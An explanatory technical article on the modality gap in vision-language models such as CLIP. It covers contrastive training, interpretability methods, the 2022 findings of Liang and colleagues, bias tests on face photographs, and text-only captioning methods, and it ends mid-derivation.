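# Using interpretability findings to fix the modality gap and related failures in vision-language models

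## How vision-language models compare images with text, and how researchers look inside them

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with both images and text. Some of these models score how well a picture fits a sentence, which is useful for image search and for sorting pictures into categories. Others take a picture and a question and write an answer. Both kinds convert their inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the models that score pictures against sentences, image vectors and text vectors end up in separate regions of the space they share. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a type of input such as image or text.

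Interpretability research tries to work out what the vectors inside a neural network represent and how they lead to its output. Since 2022, researchers have used its findings to design corrections for the modality gap and related failures, such as answering "yellow" when the picture shows a blue banana. Judging these corrections requires some knowledge of how the models work and what each kind of analysis can establish.

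### Models that score an image against a text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a contrastive model. It has two separate networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP rescales these vectors, called embeddings, to length one, so they lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. SigLIP, a later family of models, has the same two-encoder layout.

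Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image in the batch with every text. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score higher than the wrong combinations. For the images, the loss (the number that training reduces) is

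$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, $N$ the number of pairs and $\tau$ the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same from each caption to all the images, and CLIP's training minimises the average of the two.

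The temperature divides every similarity, so a low value magnifies small differences. Radford and colleagues made it a learned parameter, starting at 0.07, and prevented it from scaling similarities by more than 100 because training was unstable without a limit. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP finished training at that limit, with a temperature of 0.01.

Take an image whose cosine similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with one wrong caption. Dividing by 0.01 gives 30 and 25, and the right caption gets a probability of

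$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.993.$$

At a temperature of 0.07, the same two similarities would give the right caption a probability of about 0.67, and at a temperature of 1 they would give it 0.51. The right caption needs a larger lead when there are more wrong captions. At a temperature of 0.01, if all 32,767 wrong captions in a full batch scored 0.25, the right one would get a probability of less than 0.005, and it would need a lead of a little over 0.10 to reach 0.5.

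The probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If both fall by 0.20, to 0.10 and 0.05, it is still 0.993, because the common amount cancels. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the vectors for an image and its caption can point in quite different directions while the loss is close to zero. The loss therefore allows a separation between images and texts, though that alone doesn't explain why one arises.

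### Classification and two kinds of search

In zero-shot classification, a contrastive model sorts images into categories without a classifier trained for them. The text encoder embeds the name of each class, and the model picks the class whose embedding (the class prototype) is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name, and another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

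Search uses the same similarities. In standard retrieval, the query is in one modality and all the candidates are in the other, as when a sentence is used to find the matching photograph among thousands. Every comparison therefore crosses the modality gap, as in zero-shot classification. If the gap lowered every image-text similarity by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

Mixed retrieval is different because it ranks images and texts together. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text query for Mount Fuji. A photograph of the mountain can rank below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper" because two texts tend to score higher together than a text and an image. The paper's search pools may also contain documents with both a picture and a text, which CLIP represents by a weighted average of the two embeddings.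 A gap that is harmless in one task can therefore badly hurt results in another, so an improvement in mixed retrieval is weak evidence that classification will improve too.

### Models that write text

A generative model has three parts: an image encoder, an adapter and a language model. In LLaVA, a particularly simple example from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of vectors for different parts of the picture. The adapter, a single trainable matrix, converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called visual tokens. The language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question, then writes its answer piece by piece. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) explain in *A failure of Imagination* that Qwen2.5-VL works the same way, with its language model treating visual tokens just like word embeddings.

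Newer models keep the same basic design but change its components. Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP-2 as its encoder, and its adapter, a small two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one visual token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes how the model injects visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. PaliGemma, which Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) examined in *Process then Retrieve*, turns an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 visual tokens. Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video from the start, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) it still has an image encoder that makes visual tokens for the language model.

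These models can answer a question without scoring a whole image against a whole text. Errors can start in more places, though. The encoder may leave out a detail, the adapter may lose it, or the language model may receive it and still write something else.

### The tools

The analysis that takes the least compute uses only the final embeddings. Researchers average all the image embeddings to get the image centroid, average all the text embeddings to get the text centroid, and subtract the text centroid from the image centroid to get the gap vector. The length of this vector is the usual measure of the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found a length of 0.82 in CLIP, where embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. Researchers also compare the principal directions of the two sets of embeddings, which are the directions along which each set varies most, because two sets can have the same centroid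 and still vary in different directions.

The most common tool for looking inside a network is the probe, a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations without changing the model. Activations are the intermediate vectors a model computes before its output. If a probe predicts an object's colour well, the activations contain information about that colour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the ways that probe results can mislead. Even a randomised network's activations contain a lot of decodable information, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One safeguard is to train the probe on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. As another safeguard, Singh and colleagues retrained their probes on a language model with random weights.

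Probes can detect only what researchers have labeled. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) groups them with unsupervised methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation using a few features from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activation from those features. Researchers can guess what a feature stands for by inspecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. The reconstruction loses some information, which matters when researchers use the features to edit a model.

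Ablation means removing part of a model, often an attention head, and measuring what changes. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between positions in the input. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two versions. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use. A head can matter even if removing it has little effect, because another head may do the same job. In that case, removing both heads has a large effect.

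In activation patching, researchers run the model on a source input, then run it on a target input and replace an activation with the corresponding one from the source run. If the output shifts towards the source's output, the activation affects the output. Steering changes an activation, usually by adding a vector such as the difference between the average activations for two sets of inputs. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes patching, which tests whether an activation affects a prediction, from steering, which tests whether changing the activation gives control over the output.

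### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that it can extract information from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe after the model, and that the probe's accuracy doesn't involve the model's own predictions. He cites an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a property from the activations even though it was the same in every training example and therefore of no use for the task.

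Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that probes can both overstate and understate what a network uses. They trained a small image transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error, and then compared probes with patching in each layer. In the last layers, probes recovered the total count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the activation of one shape from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. They tentatively explain that the network still reads from the shapes in the middle layers but has stopped by the last ones. The study covers one model on synthetic pictures, with 20 patched pairs, so it doesn't show how common the mismatch is, but it does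 show that probe accuracy can't be treated as a measure of what a network uses.

Large language models show something similar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and split it into features from a sparse autoencoder. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

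Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten generative models on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes could decode the colour about as well when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so decodability could not account for the errors. When they replaced activations from the altered picture with activations from a normal one, 60 to 84% of answers flipped to the usual colour. This patch covered every position, so the later layers received the other run's entire state and the answer more or less had to follow. Patching subsets of positions was more informative. Patching only the visual tokens kept most or all of the effect, patching only the text tokens did almost nothing, and patching only the last position, the usual practice in text-only models, flipped 0 to 1% of answers.

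Better designs combine probing with intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carries a property, removed that direction and measured the change in behaviour. For diagrams, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) takes the activations where probe accuracy is highest, replaces them with the dataset average, and repeats the replacement at random positions as a control. The control is needed because replacing activations at any position might lower the model's accuracy.

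### One name for two gaps

Papers use "modality gap" for at least two different quantities. In work on contrastive models, it means the geometric separation between image embeddings and text embeddings. In work on generative models, it often means a difference in test scores, for which "accuracy gap between modalities" is a clearer name. Some papers use the term for several things at once. Shanbhag and colleagues, for example, apply it to geometric separation, the late processing of visual information, and a model's over-reliance on text.

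*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines the modality gap as accuracy on a text-only question minus accuracy on the same question with some words replaced by pictures. In a question about drawing aces from a deck, for instance, pictures from an image generator replace "cards" and "aces". All 42 generative models tested did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so longer input is not the cause. Accuracy fell much less when the pictures showed the written words instead of the things they name, which suggests that most of the loss comes from difficulty recognising the things depicted. Some of the loss may also come from unclear pictures, since two human annotators picked the intended concept only about nine times in ten.

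The calculation of the accuracy gap doesn't use the distance between the image and text centroids. Moving CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together may or may not help a generative model that uses CLIP's encoder, so the effect has to be tested on the generative model itself. Unlike a distance, an accuracy gap can also change sign, depending on whether a model does better with images or text. Singh and colleagues asked models to count rectangles and trapeziums, given either as a picture or as a list of line coordinates in code. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the picture. LLaVA failed at both, with 6% correct from the picture and 7% from the code.

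## The discovery of the modality gap in 2022

In March 2022, Liang and four colleagues at Stanford University posted what they believed was the first description of the modality gap as a general phenomenon. They fed matching pairs, such as photographs and their captions, into trained contrastive models and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The two modalities formed separate clusters. The same thing happened in models trained to match text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences, so the separation wasn't specific to CLIP.

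The clusters also appeared when the researchers ran the same encoders with random weights, before any training. The researchers therefore attribute the clusters to how the networks are initialized, rather than to differences between pictures and sentences or between the encoders' designs. In their explanation, an untrained network sends all its inputs to a narrow region of the embedding space, and two networks with different random weights send them to different regions. Contrastive training then fails to bring the two regions together.

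### A narrow cone for each encoder

The researchers measured how widely three encoders spread their embeddings. One was a ResNet image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the other two were CLIP's image and text encoders, which are both transformers. For each encoder, they embedded 5,000 images or captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, vectors that point evenly in all directions have an average cosine close to 0. The averages they found were much higher.

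| Encoder | Trained, real inputs | Random weights, real inputs | Random weights, random noise as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Image transformer | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Text transformer | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

An average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, much narrower than an even spread would give. In the trained encoders, even the least similar pair had a cosine slightly above 0. Liang and colleagues call this concentration the cone effect.

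Researchers had already seen the cone effect in language models such as BERT, and usually explained it by saying that some words occur far more often than others, which biases training. Word frequency can't fully explain the effect if it appears before training and with noise as input. Its strength does vary, though. The untrained text transformer had a lower average cosine similarity on noise than the trained one had on real captions, and some pairs of embeddings from the untrained transformers had negative cosine similarities. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that both the cone effect and the modality gap are considerably stronger on medical datasets, and attributes this to their lower visual and semantic diversity.

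### Why random layers draw vectors together

The researchers then looked for the part of a network that produces the cone. They passed random vectors of 512 numbers through stacks of layers with random weights. When each layer only multiplied its input by a matrix and added a bias (a fixed vector), there was little cone effect. When a non-linear function followed each layer, the average cosine rose quickly with depth. The average cosine reached 0.99 after two layers with the sigmoid, a function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.

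ReLU, another common non-linear function, replaces every negative number with zero. Its outputs therefore all lie in the same corner of the space, where no two vectors can be more than a right angle apart. For a very wide random layer without biases, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two input vectors of equal length are at right angles. Before ReLU, each coordinate of the two outputs is an independent draw from a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. After ReLU, the product of the two coordinates averages $\sigma^2/2\pi$ and the square of each averages $\sigma^2/2$, so the cosine is

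$$\frac{\sigma^2/2\pi}{\sigma^2/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

A second such layer raises the cosine to about 0.49 and a third to about 0.60.

Liang and colleagues prove a more general version that includes biases. Suppose two fixed vectors pass through the same layer, which has random, normally distributed weights and biases and is followed by ReLU. With high probability, the outputs have a higher cosine than the inputs, and the chance of an exception shrinks as the layer gets wider. The theorem requires that the inputs aren't already too close in direction. If one is $r$ times as long as the other, their cosine must be below $2/(r+1/r)$. This limit is 1 for vectors of equal length, which excludes only identical vectors, and 0.8 if one vector is twice as long as the other.

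The theorem covers a single layer with random weights, so it explains the cone at the start of training better than the cone at the end. None of the three encoders in the table ends with a ReLU, so their positive cosines are not simply the result of setting negative outputs to zero.

The two encoders' cones would produce no gap if they pointed the same way. To check whether they do, the researchers initialised the same network 25 times with different random weights and gave every copy the same data. Each copy produced a different cone. This held for all three architectures and for noise inputs. Even two encoders with the same design and inputs would therefore start with a gap between their embeddings.

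A second theorem explains why the random weights matter so much. Let $h$ be one number in a layer's output and $\Theta$ all the random weights and biases that produce it. The number varies partly because the inputs differ and partly because the weights could have come out differently. Under mild assumptions, the share due to the weights satisfies

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[h\mid\Theta]\big]}{\operatorname{Var}[h]} \ge \beta,$$

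where $\beta$ is close to the average cosine between the previous layer's outputs for different inputs. If that average is 0.9, at least about 90% of the variation comes from the weights. In a deep random network, then, the choice of input has little influence on where an embedding lands, and the random draw of the weights settles most of it.

### Shifting the embeddings to test the loss

Training could in principle remove a gap that exists at the start. To find out why it doesn't, Liang and colleagues measured how CLIP's contrastive loss changes when the two modalities move closer together. They computed the gap vector from 5,000 image-caption pairs:

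$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an image embedding, $y_i$ a text embedding and $n$ the number of pairs. Then they subtracted a multiple of this vector from every image embedding, added the same multiple to every text embedding, and rescaled the results to length one:

$$x_i' = \operatorname{Normalize}(x_i-\lambda g), \qquad y_i' = \operatorname{Normalize}(y_i+\lambda g).$$

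$\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. After the shift but before rescaling, the distance between the two centroids is $|1-2\lambda|$ times the original distance. A value of 0.5 makes them coincide, a larger value pushes the modalities past each other, and a negative value moves them further apart. Rescaling alters the distances somewhat, so the researchers remeasured the gap after each shift. The method changes only the finished embeddings and needs no retraining, so it can be used as a correction as well as a diagnostic tool.

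At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, none of the shifts tested gave a lower loss than the original embeddings, whose centroids were 0.82 apart. Moving the modalities closer raised the loss. The loss had a second, local minimum where the text embeddings had moved past the image embeddings to the other side, and a barrier of higher loss separated the two minima. At higher temperatures, this barrier gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

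The minimum at 0.82 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training had already adjusted both encoders to reduce this loss at close to this temperature, and almost any change to a trained model tends to raise its training loss. The comparison between temperatures is more informative because the best distance changed even though the embeddings stayed the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1. Higher temperatures produced smaller gaps, but only temperatures of 0.1 and 1 significantly reduced or closed the gap. This is better evidence than the shifts because the embeddings could move in any direction. The researchers measured only the length of the gap vector in these runs, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning at a high temperature improves classification or search.

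### A small simulation with mismatched pairs

To find out why a low temperature would keep images and texts apart, Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on an ordinary three-dimensional sphere. The images sit on the equator, 15 degrees apart. The texts start above the equator and move down towards the images. Two of the pairs are mismatched, so that each of their images is closer to the other's caption than to its own.

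With the mismatched pairs, the simulation reproduced the pattern in CLIP. At a low temperature the loss was lowest with some distance between the modalities, and at a high temperature it was lowest with none. When the researchers corrected the mismatch, the barrier disappeared.

The geometry explains the result. If $\theta$ is the angle between the texts and the north pole, and $\phi$ is the position along the equator, the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$ is

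$$x_i\cdot y_j = \sin\theta\,\cos(\phi_i-\phi_j).$$

All the similarities contain the same factor $\sin\theta$, which is 1 when the texts are on the equator and shrinks as they move up. So a larger gap makes every difference between similarities smaller. The highest-scoring caption for an image therefore loses some of its lead, which is bad if that caption is the image's own and good if it is a wrong one.

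At a temperature of 0.01, the mismatched pairs affect the loss more. With the texts on the equator, the wrong caption's cosine similarity is higher than the right one's by $1-\cos 15^\circ\approx 0.034$. Dividing by the temperature gives 3.4, which makes the wrong caption about 30 times as probable as the right one. The four good pairs have little room to improve, since each already gives its right caption a probability well over 90%. The full loss is about 1.19 with the texts on the equator and about 0.83 with the texts 60 degrees above it. At a temperature of 1, all the captions have similar probabilities, the mismatched pairs add little to the loss, and the loss is lowest with the texts on the equator.

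In this account, the gap limits the loss from pairs that the model gets wrong. Real data contain many such pairs, because captions can be wrong or can fit several images almost equally well. But an example with six points on a sphere can only show that hard pairs and a low temperature are enough to produce the pattern. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which give the model other ways to reduce the loss from a mismatch.

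### Training with and without a starting gap

To separate the effect of the starting position from the effect of the loss, the researchers trained two versions of CLIP from scratch. The first started normally, with random weights and a gap of 1.19. For the second, they cut the starting gap to 0.04 by rotating all the text embeddings together to lie as close as possible to the image embeddings, a method others had used to align word embeddings from different languages. The rotation changed the text embeddings' position relative to the image embeddings but kept the angles among the text embeddings the same.

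Each version was trained on COCO captions three times, with different random seeds and a temperature of 0.01. The normal version's gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30, and the rotated version's gap grew from almost zero to 0.75.

If the starting cones were the only cause, the rotated version's gap should have stayed close to zero. If the loss were the only cause, both versions should have ended with gaps of about the same length. Instead, the rotated version's gap was only 57% as long as the other's, and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly ±0.04 and ±0.06, are far too small to account for the difference. So in this setting both causes contributed, and the loss created a gap rather than only preserving an existing one.

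It is less clear how far these gap sizes carry over to CLIP itself. These runs used a tiny fraction of CLIP's training data and batches of 64 pairs, compared with CLIP's 32,768. They also used CLIP's final temperature throughout, whereas CLIP's own training began at 0.07, which should create less pressure towards a gap. The released CLIP model has a gap of 0.82, well below the 1.30 that the small model reached from a normal start.

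Later papers dispute the causes proposed in 2022. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even without those factors, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes the gap to the information imbalance between images and captions.

### What shifting did to accuracy

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the gap affects zero-shot classification. They used the same shifting method on five test sets, with a separate gap vector for each, and measured performance at a range of distances.

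The largest gain the paper highlights was on EuroSAT, where the task is to recognise types of land use in satellite photographs. A smaller gap than the original worked best, raising accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object, a larger gap worked best, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%. A larger gap was also best for house numbers photographed from the street, with a gain of 0.07 percentage points, and for detecting hateful memes, where the score rose from 0.580 to 0.581 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

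The researchers chose each of these distances based on results from the task itself, and they didn't describe a separate set of images for choosing the shift. Since the options included no shift at all, the best result could never be worse than the original, and some small gain was likely from chance alone. The changes on house numbers and memes are so small that they don't mean much. The EuroSAT gain of more than two points is harder to dismiss, but someone with a new classification task and no labelled images still wouldn't know how far to shift the embeddings, or in which direction.

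Most of the paper's positive examples involve making the gap larger, and the researchers present its length as adjustable for a given task. They never claim that the gap should be closed, and they leave both its relation to performance and other ways of changing it to future work.

### Offensive labels on photographs of faces

Their last experiment examined a harm that Radford and colleagues had documented when they introduced CLIP. The test uses FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age. The model chooses among 14 ordinary labels, such as "black woman", and seven offensive ones: "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". In the original test, the share of photographs that CLIP put in the crime-related categories ranged from 1.3% to 24.9% depending on race.

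Liang and colleagues repeated the test on 10,954 photographs. Their rates differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI had tested a version of CLIP that it didn't release. They took the gap vector from COCO this time and shifted the embeddings to several distances. The table gives the share of photographs with an offensive top label for three of the seven racial groups, along with overall accuracy.

| Distance between centroids | White | Black | Middle Eastern | Accuracy |
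|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 23.7% | 2.3% | 16.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.82 (original) | 15.7% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.97 | 13.7% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| 1.29 | 47.8% | 42.4% | 21.0% | 40.8% |

Widening the gap to 0.97 reduced offensive labels for all seven groups, though for most the rate was already low and fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 0.78 percentage points, based on the paper's accuracy figures, but its text gives the drop as 0.0008, or 0.08 points.

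Nearly closing the gap raised the rate of crime-related labels for every group, and the rate of offensive labels for Latino faces from 2.8% to 11.9%. Widening the gap too far made the model assign non-human labels to more than 40% of both Black and White faces. Good settings therefore fall within a narrow range, which the researchers could find only by measuring offensive labels at several distances. They evaluated the 0.97 setting on those same photographs, so it is uncertain whether it would work as well on others.

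The reduction is also unlikely to reflect any change in how the model represents people. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that a shift along the gap vector raises the scores of some labels more than others, whatever the image. Widening the gap may simply have lowered the scores of the offensive labels relative to the ordinary ones for every photograph.

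## Training on text and testing on images, 2022 to 2026

Captioned photographs are expensive to collect, while text is plentiful. A developer could train a captioning model on CLIP's text embeddings alone, then give it image embeddings in use. This would work perfectly if every image had the same embedding as its caption. The two differ because of the modality gap, but if the gap is nearly the same vector for every pair, subtracting it might be enough to make the method work.

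### How constant the gap is

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, subtracted each caption's embedding from its image's embedding and compared the direction of this gap with the average gap over all pairs. For CLIP on COCO, the cosine similarity averaged 0.70 for single pairs and 0.94 when they first averaged the embeddings for each kind of object. Class averages on ImageNet gave 0.83, and single pairs in three other contrastive models gave 0.67 to 0.79.

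A cosine of 0.70 leaves a lot of variation between pairs. The difference between an image and its caption had an average length of 1.18, compared with about 0.82 for CLIP's gap vector. On average, the squared length splits into a part for the constant offset and a part for whatever is specific to the pair:

$$1.18^2 \approx 0.82^2 + 0.85^2$$

So the pair-specific part is about as long as the offset, and subtracting the gap vector removes only about half of the squared distance.

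The gap vector is also nearly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another, so images differ very little along the gap. Zhang and colleagues took each image's deviation from the image centroid and computed its cosine with the gap vector. The cosines averaged zero, as expected because deviations from a mean cancel out. Their standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with about 0.04 for random directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space.

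A linear classifier multiplies an embedding by a matrix of weights $W$. If an image embedding is $x = y + g$, where $y$ is the caption's embedding and $g$ the gap vector, then $Wx = Wy + Wg$, and the classifier gives the image and caption the same scores whenever $Wg = 0$. Zhang and colleagues prove that training makes $Wg = 0$ if the gap is exactly constant and orthogonal, the image embeddings average zero in all other directions, and the loss is a squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Every image has the same value along $g$, so that direction can't help tell classes apart, and the penalty drives its weights to zero.

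To test this, they trained classifiers on one modality to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO, then tested them on the other. They also tried mean-centering, subtracting the training modality's centroid during training and the other modality's centroid during testing. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 80 kinds of object. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that were right.

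| Training → test | Classifier | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image → text | Linear | 67.9 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| Image → text | Two-layer | 71.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Text → image | Linear | 66.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
| Text → image | Two-layer | 68.3 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

The classifiers transferred fairly well even with the modality gap. If the proof's conditions held exactly, mean-centering would make no difference to the linear classifiers, but it raised their accuracy by 7.4 points in one direction of transfer and lowered it by 0.6 in the other. On ImageNet, for classifiers trained on text and tested on images, mean-centering changed accuracy by about one point, up for the linear classifier and down for the two-layer one. So the evidence that removing the offset helps is weaker for training on text than for training on images.

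### Finding a classifier's errors with text

In the paper's main application, a classifier is trained on images and tested on text. Testing whether a bird classifier relies on the background would normally require photographs of waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues wrote descriptions instead. They combined 200 species with four places, put each combination into 80 templates, and fed the text embeddings to the classifier. They used the average probability of the correct class to predict the classifier's accuracy on real photographs.

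In the classifier's training images, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. For waterbirds on land, the accuracy predicted from text was 32.6% and the true accuracy was 32.3%. For landbirds on water, the predicted accuracy was 70.3% and the true accuracy was 65.2%.

A test with coloured shapes went less well. The classifier had seen only orange triangles and green squares in training, and testing it on text correctly predicted that it would fail on green triangles and orange squares. But the text test also predicted about 50% accuracy on pink triangles, and the classifier got 98.6% of those images right. The paper counts pink triangles among the correctly identified errors, which its own image results contradict. Across all the groups in each of three datasets, the correlation between results on text and on images was 0.68 to 0.79. That is high enough to suggest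 which images to collect, but a developer would still need the images to confirm an error.

The researchers then continued training the classifiers on descriptions of the groups they got wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% for waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% for landbirds on water, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell by less than a percentage point. A training method called GDRO, which needs background labels for the training images, reached 73.7% for waterbirds on land. In a second test, classifiers predicted gender from photographs of faces, with a training set in which only 0.3% of faces were Black. The text training raised accuracy on Black faces only from 90.0% to 90.8%.

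The method works only for classifiers built on a contrastive model's embeddings, and someone has to list the relevant attributes, such as places or colours, by hand. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) tries to remove both limits by using CLIP as a stand-in for other image classifiers and having a large language model list the attributes.

### Captioners that never see an image in training

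Two papers from November 2022 train image captioning models on text alone. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP* (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, 2022) introduces CapDec, and *I can't believe there's no images!* (Gu, Clark and Kembhavi, 2022) introduces CLOSE. Both methods encode a caption with CLIP's frozen text encoder and train a language model to reconstruct the caption from the embedding. At test time, the language model receives an image embedding instead.

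Training on text and testing on images works badly on its own. CLOSE scored 16.4 this way on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human ones that gives more weight to rarer phrases. The same model trained on images scored 113.2.

Both groups fixed much of this by adding random noise to every text embedding during training. Gu and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each dimension, then rescaled the embedding to length one. CIDEr rose from 16.4 to 80.5, and to 95.4 when they tuned the noise level on validation data. They also tried having the model take one caption and write a different caption of the same image. This scored 68.7 even without noise, probably because the model had already learned to tolerate differences between descriptions of the same scene. Adding noise raised the score to 95.3.

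The benefit of adding noise varied by task. When the task was to judge whether an image supports a sentence, noise raised accuracy from 68.2% to 75.9%. Training on images gave 77.7%. On a standard set of questions about images, noise lowered accuracy slightly, from 60.2% to 59.6%.

Nukrai and colleagues chose their noise level from captions alone. They measured how far apart the embeddings of five captions of the same picture lie, using captions for only 15 pictures, and arrived at a variance of 0.016 in each dimension. Their method, CapDec, reached a CIDEr of 91.8 on COCO. As a control, they added noise while training a captioner on image embeddings, and this didn't improve it. So the noise helps because of the switch from text to images, not because it improves captioners in general.

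Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, combined noise with mean-centering. They describe the difference between an image embedding and its caption's embedding as

$$x_i - y_i = g + \epsilon_i,$$

where $g$ is the constant gap vector, orthogonal to the variation within each modality because, in their account, training doesn't push embeddings in that direction. The remainder $\epsilon_i$ differs from pair to pair, and they treat it as random. Each step of the method deals with one part of this picture:

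1. Connect: take a trained contrastive model, which already places related images and texts in corresponding positions.
2. Collapse: subtract the text centroid from text embeddings during training and the image centroid from image embeddings at test time, which removes $g$.
3. Corrupt: add normally distributed noise to the text embeddings during training, so that the captioner learns to cope with $\epsilon_i$.

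They tested the steps separately, using CLIP for images and ImageBind for sound and video. ImageBind is a contrastive model that covers more modalities than CLIP. ROUGE-L measures how many words a generated caption shares, in the same order, with a human-written one.

| Correction | Images (CIDEr) | Sound (ROUGE-L) | Video (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.2 |
| Mean-centering | 25.2 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
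| Noise | 87.6 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Both | 93.3 | 23.0 | 26.9 |

The same captioner scored 106.6 on CIDEr when trained on all of COCO's image-caption pairs, so text-only training with both corrections came fairly close. Adding noise accounts for most of the gain on images, while the two corrections help about equally on sound and video.

### Why noise helps after the means match

Mean-centering brings the centroids of the image and text embeddings together, but it leaves the part of the difference that is specific to each image-caption pair, which is about as long as the gap was. A captioner trained only on exact text embeddings can rely on tiny differences between them, and it then treats an image embedding as a different sentence. Adding noise to the text embeddings during training trains the captioner to write the same caption for a range of inputs.

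Nukrai and colleagues picture this range as a ball around the text embedding that is likely to contain the image embedding. Without mean-centering, that can't be literally right, because their noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13 along any one direction and the images are about 0.8 away along the gap.

A linear model suggests a better explanation. If $t$ is the target, $\sigma$ the noise level and $n$ a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared error is

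$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(y+\sigma n)-t\|^2 = \|Wy-t\|^2+\sigma^2\|W\|^2.$$

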